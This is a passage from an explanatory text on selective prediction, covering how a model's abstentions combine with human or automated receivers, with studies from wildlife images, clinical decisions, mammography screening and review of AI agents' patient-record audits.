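| Estimate by situation | Context sensors and past error counts | Faulty or forged readings, conditions that no sensor measures |
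| Weighing several outputs | Error rates of the sources and their dependence | A cause that affects several sources at once |

Kamath and colleagues' random forest combined information from the model with a fact about context, the length of the passage. Removing the model's probabilities reduced the forest's coverage at 80% accuracy from 56% to 25%, while removing the passage length reduced it to 52%. The probabilities were far more informative, but the passage length added information they lacked. A count of video frames could similarly supplement Gemini's confidence, which hardly changed when most of the frames were missing.

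The changes that Galil and El-Yaniv made to images would not affect a context sensor such as a rain gauge. They also leave the model's accuracy unchanged, so an error rate measured separately for each situation would still be right on average. An estimator that also used the model's confidence would be vulnerable to these changes. An ordinary adversarial attack changes the model's answers, so the measured error rate would be too low even though the context readings stayed the same.

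Context estimates are also vulnerable, in their case to wrong readings. A forged GPS position could make a wrapper treat New York as Germany, and a fog sensor stuck on "clear" would give the earlier detector a reliability of 95% when the detector is right half the time. Over time, such errors also corrupt the record for rare situations, as the calculation for CUBICS showed. If a network detects rain from the camera's own images, a dirty lens can impair both the detector and the rain estimate.

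## What happens to the cases a model declines

Selective risk measures errors only among the outputs a component accepts. A declined case still needs a decision, which comes from a person, another model or an automatic fallback such as slowing down. Each of these takes time and makes mistakes, so the whole system can make many errors even when the component's selective risk is low.

### The error rate of the whole system

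If c is the coverage, r the selective risk and e the receiver's error rate on the declined cases, then

system error = c · r + (1 − c) · e.

If errors differ in severity or the receiver's time is expensive, the same formula works with average losses in place of error rates.

As with learning to defer, the receiver's error rate on the declined cases matters, not its average over all cases. Suppose again that 10 images in 100 are foggy, and that the detector from the earlier example is wrong on 5% of clear images and 50% of foggy ones. It passes every foggy image to a remote operator, who sees the same picture and is wrong on 3% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones.

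| Who decides | Errors per 100 images |
|---|---|
| Detector on all images | 9.5 |
| Operator on all images | 8.7 |
| Detector on clear images, operator on foggy ones | 10.5 |
| Operator on clear images, detector on foggy ones | 7.7 |

Abstention lowers the detector's selective risk from 9.5% to 5%, and the operator's average error rate, 8.7%, is also below the detector's original 9.5%. Yet the combined system makes more errors than either would alone. A designer who used the operator's average for e would have expected a system error of 5.4%.

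Suppose a model answers a fraction c of cases and passes the rest to a receiver. If the receiver's error rate on the declined cases is e and the model's would have been m, abstaining changes the system's error rate by (1 − c)(e − m). Abstention therefore reduces errors only if the receiver does better than the model on those cases, which is the learning-to-defer rule applied to a whole group. To check this, a designer has to measure both the model and the receiver on a sample of declined cases with known answers.

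### Images that are hard for models and people

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, made such a measurement with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether a photograph contains an animal. On the data used to design the system, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and an ensemble of models on 97.2%. The system declined the roughly 1% of images whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range. On test images, the models were right on 97.8% of the accepted images and 57.7% of the declined ones.

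The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to label 80 of the declined images, half of which the models had classified correctly. When participants didn't see the models' predictions, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the models had classified correctly and on 50.5% of the others, which is no better than guessing.

At those rates, people would correct about 21 errors in every 100 declined images and introduce about 19 new ones. Because the system declines so few images, its overall accuracy would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the 80 images were not a random sample of the declined ones and the participants may have had less practice than the volunteers. Still, the estimated gain is far smaller than one would expect from the volunteers' average accuracy.

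The experiment mainly aimed to find out what to tell a person about a declined case. Each participant saw 20 images with each of four kinds of message. The table gives the average accuracy. The last two values are calculated from published averages over pairs of messages.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
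| Both | about 59% |

Participants did better when they knew that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but the study did not test this explanation. Showing participants only the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images that the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images that it had misclassified. Correct predictions helped less than incorrect ones hurt because people already classified most of those images correctly on their own.

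By these figures, showing the prediction alone is better than showing nothing only if the model is right on more than 63% of the declined images (8.7 divided by 5.1 + 8.7). The models were right on 57.7%, slightly too few. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same result with every dataset or group of users. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better when told that the model had deferred, but the effects of the messages combined differently for them.

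### What users notice

A system that declines to answer might lose its users' trust. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated system that helped people decide whether a phrase described a laptop or a jacket. Of the 30 phrases, 20 were clear and 10 were ambiguous, such as a request for quality regardless of brand. The system always gave correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, it gave correct suggestions to one group, wrong suggestions to another and none to a third. The analysis covered 108 participants.

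On the ambiguous phrases, participants chose the right label 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy compared with abstention, while the gain from correct ones was not statistically significant. If people responded the same way to a system that gave both, its suggestions would have to be right about 79% of the time to be better than abstaining. Few systems are likely to be that accurate on cases chosen for their ambiguity.

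The three groups rated the system's performance, competence and trustworthiness similarly. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstention need not damage a system's credibility. The result is also a reason for caution about user ratings, because people the system had misled rated it about as highly as those it had helped. In the group given wrong suggestions, 56% reported that the suggestions had not influenced them.

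### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Doctors often answer several questions about one patient, and a system may answer some and decline others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this situation with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians made treatment decisions in written cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own standard treatment.

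Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. One randomly chosen group saw every score. For the other group, the system replaced potentially harmful scores with a message that the model "defers to you". The table shows the results for scores that the system withheld or would have withheld. False negatives are needed treatments that clinicians did not give, and false positives are unneeded ones that they gave.

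| Condition | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Harmful predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought false positives back almost to the level without AI, but false negatives remained as high as with the wrong predictions. Clinicians left out 42 of every 100 needed treatments, compared with 31 without AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

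The paper offers two possible explanations for the rise in false negatives. Clinicians may have taken the model's abstention as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. False negatives rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

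The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference from the other conditions. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of those were correct. A real system would withhold many more correct predictions, as the Serengeti system did. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond when abstention is almost always justified.

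The term e in the formula for system error thus depends on what the system tells the receiver as well as on how hard the cases are. Many evaluations of selective prediction overlook this. They combine a model's outputs with people's earlier decisions on the same cases, which assumes that people would decide the same way after being told that the model had abstained.

A fair test of provisional evidence would show people a doubtful prediction together with an accurate probability that it is wrong, and none of the three experiments did this. The Serengeti message that gave both the deferral and the prediction came closest, but it did no better than the deferral alone. Jabbour and colleagues showed numerical scores, but selected predictions that were nearly all wrong. Under Bayes' theorem, weak evidence should get little weight, but the participants in these studies often gave it too much.

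### Simulated deferral in breast screening

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns when to rely on a medical AI model and when to defer to clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings in its tests as "hypothetical". One test used a large set of mammograms from the UK, where two readers examine each scan and an arbitration process settles disagreements. At the same rate of missed cancers, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this workflow and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening tests, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial models, compared with the model or the clinicians alone.

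These results come from a simulation on recorded cases. When CoDoC deferred a case, the simulation used the decision clinicians had already made, without knowing that software would select their cases. Such a study can show that a model and clinicians make different errors and that a rule can exploit the difference, but not how clinicians would read a scan after being told that the software had declined it, or how well they would work if they saw only the difficult third of the scans.

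Recorded data also lack some true answers. If only the software flags a scan as suspicious, the woman usually had no further examination, so nobody knows whether she had cancer at the time.

### Observed use in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of software in routine use at 12 German screening sites. The analysis covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read every scan. If either found it suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

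The software marked a scan only when it was confident. It tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. The remaining 42% were unmarked, and radiologists read them in the usual way. Radiologists also read the scans tagged normal, so the software did not decide any case by itself.

The study compared scans where at least one radiologist used the software with scans where neither did. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

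The adjustment matters a lot, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. Some used it for scans tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with the software as without it, given the radiologists and the software's tag. Without the adjustment, the detection rate was only about 8% higher with the software, and the recall rate was 16% higher instead of slightly lower. The adjusted results held up in several checks, but only random assignment could rule out other differences between the groups.

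PRAIM measured the combined effect of the normal tags, the safety net and the unmarked scans, so it can't show how leaving a scan unmarked affected the radiologist who read it. It also can't yet show whether the additional diagnoses help women. Much of the increase came from diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. This early form of cancer may never become dangerous. Counting the cancers that appear between screening rounds will show whether earlier detection prevented later disease, but that takes two to three years.

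Eisemann and colleagues also simulated, as in the tests of CoDoC, what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and the recall rate 15% lower. They counted as missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the normal-tagged scans in the software group, and assumed that radiologists would read the other scans as they did in the study. However, cancers would be more than twice as common among those other scans, at 14 per 1,000 instead of 6, and readers might respond by recalling more women.

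### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula for system error to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They ask how many of an agent's cases people must review for the whole system to reach a required reliability (1 minus the system error), rather than how accurate the agent is alone.

The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether a patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The system accepted verdicts with high confidence and sent the rest to a clinician. The procedure was:

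1. On half of the cases, find the threshold that needs the least review while keeping the estimated reliability at least 5 points above the target.
2. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other half.
3. Approve the system only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability reaches the target.

The 5-point margin allows for the luck involved in choosing the best threshold on a limited sample. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed the final test with the margin, and only 46% passed without it.

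GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence ranked its verdicts better. But better ranking doesn't always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its verdicts better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, but needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. Qwen's available thresholds were too far apart, so it had to use one that gave 87.4% reliability, well above the target.

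These results depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that review of the declined cases gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whichever cases the threshold selects. They report that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right on at least 67.7% of the cases they received, but GPT-5.4 would need at least 80.5%. No clinician reviewed the declined cases, so whether clinicians would meet either figure is unknown. The Serengeti participants were right on about 60% of declined images, so the 90% assumption needs testing on the hardest audits.

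The assumption that reviewers are 90% accurate also limits the study's findings on stricter targets. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of cases. With the 5-point margin, that target requires an estimated reliability of 90%, which equals the reviewers' assumed accuracy. The accepted verdicts were less accurate than that, so the target could be met only by reviewing every case. More accurate reviewers, or a larger sample that allowed a smaller margin, would change this result even if the agents stayed the same.

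### Workload and attention

The share of cases that a system handles alone overstates the work it saves, because those cases are usually quick for people to handle. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software averaged 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Leaving the normal-tagged scans unread would therefore remove 57% of the readings but only about 43% of the reading time.

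Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would reduce a month's work from 302 hours to 3. The 302-hour figure assumes 10 seconds for each of 109,000 images. If easy images take one second, as they also estimate, the whole job would take about 33 hours without the system. The system would then save 30 hours a month instead of 299, which is still a large saving.

Workload also varies with conditions, so a designer has to plan for the busiest hour rather than the average one. If the share of foggy images rises from 10 to 40 in 100, a detector that declines all foggy images sends the operator four times as many, and these are the hardest images. An operator who can handle only 20 in 100 has to leave the other 20 to another fallback. Lowering the threshold would reduce the load but let the detector decide images that it gets wrong half the time.

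People who check accepted outputs have the opposite problem, since almost everything they see is correct. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in about every 5,800 scans tagged normal, which gives them little reason to stay alert. They read these scans in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for unmarked scans. The difference may reflect easier scans, less attention or both. The study can't separate these causes because it couldn't measure reading times without the software.

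The diagnoses give mixed evidence about whether radiologists paid less attention to scans tagged normal. Among these scans, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the software group and 23 per 100,000 in the comparison group, where neither reader used the software for the report. That difference would fit a loss of attention. But radiologists in the software group also recalled slightly more of the women with these scans (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which would not fit. The cancer counts are small (20 and 25), and these figures don't adjust for differences between the radiologists.

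Telling people that a model had deferred improved their accuracy in a session of 20 to 30 minutes, but the experiments were too short to show whether the effect would wear off over months of the same message. Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee an improvement.

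### Unnecessary abstention

An abstention is unnecessary if the model's output was correct. The receiver then spends time on a case that needed none and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the Serengeti data, 58% of the declined images were ones the models had classified correctly, and the participants got a third of such images wrong.

A poor confidence score makes this problem worse. Gemini-3.1-Pro alone gave the right verdict on 71% of the audits, but its stated confidence took only five different values, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement. Clinicians would therefore have to repeat all the audits, including the 71% that were already correct. GLM-5.2's threshold sent too few cases to review, only 10.9%. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower confidence limit was 72.5%, so the threshold failed, and even perfect reviewers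 could not have changed that. Passing would have required a margin of at least 7.5 points and review of 32% of cases.

Users may also respond differently to an abstention that seems unnecessary. In the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, the system abstained only on phrases that people also found ambiguous, so abstaining probably seemed reasonable. If it had declined an obvious description of a laptop, participants might have rated it less competent. The researchers left that test to future work.
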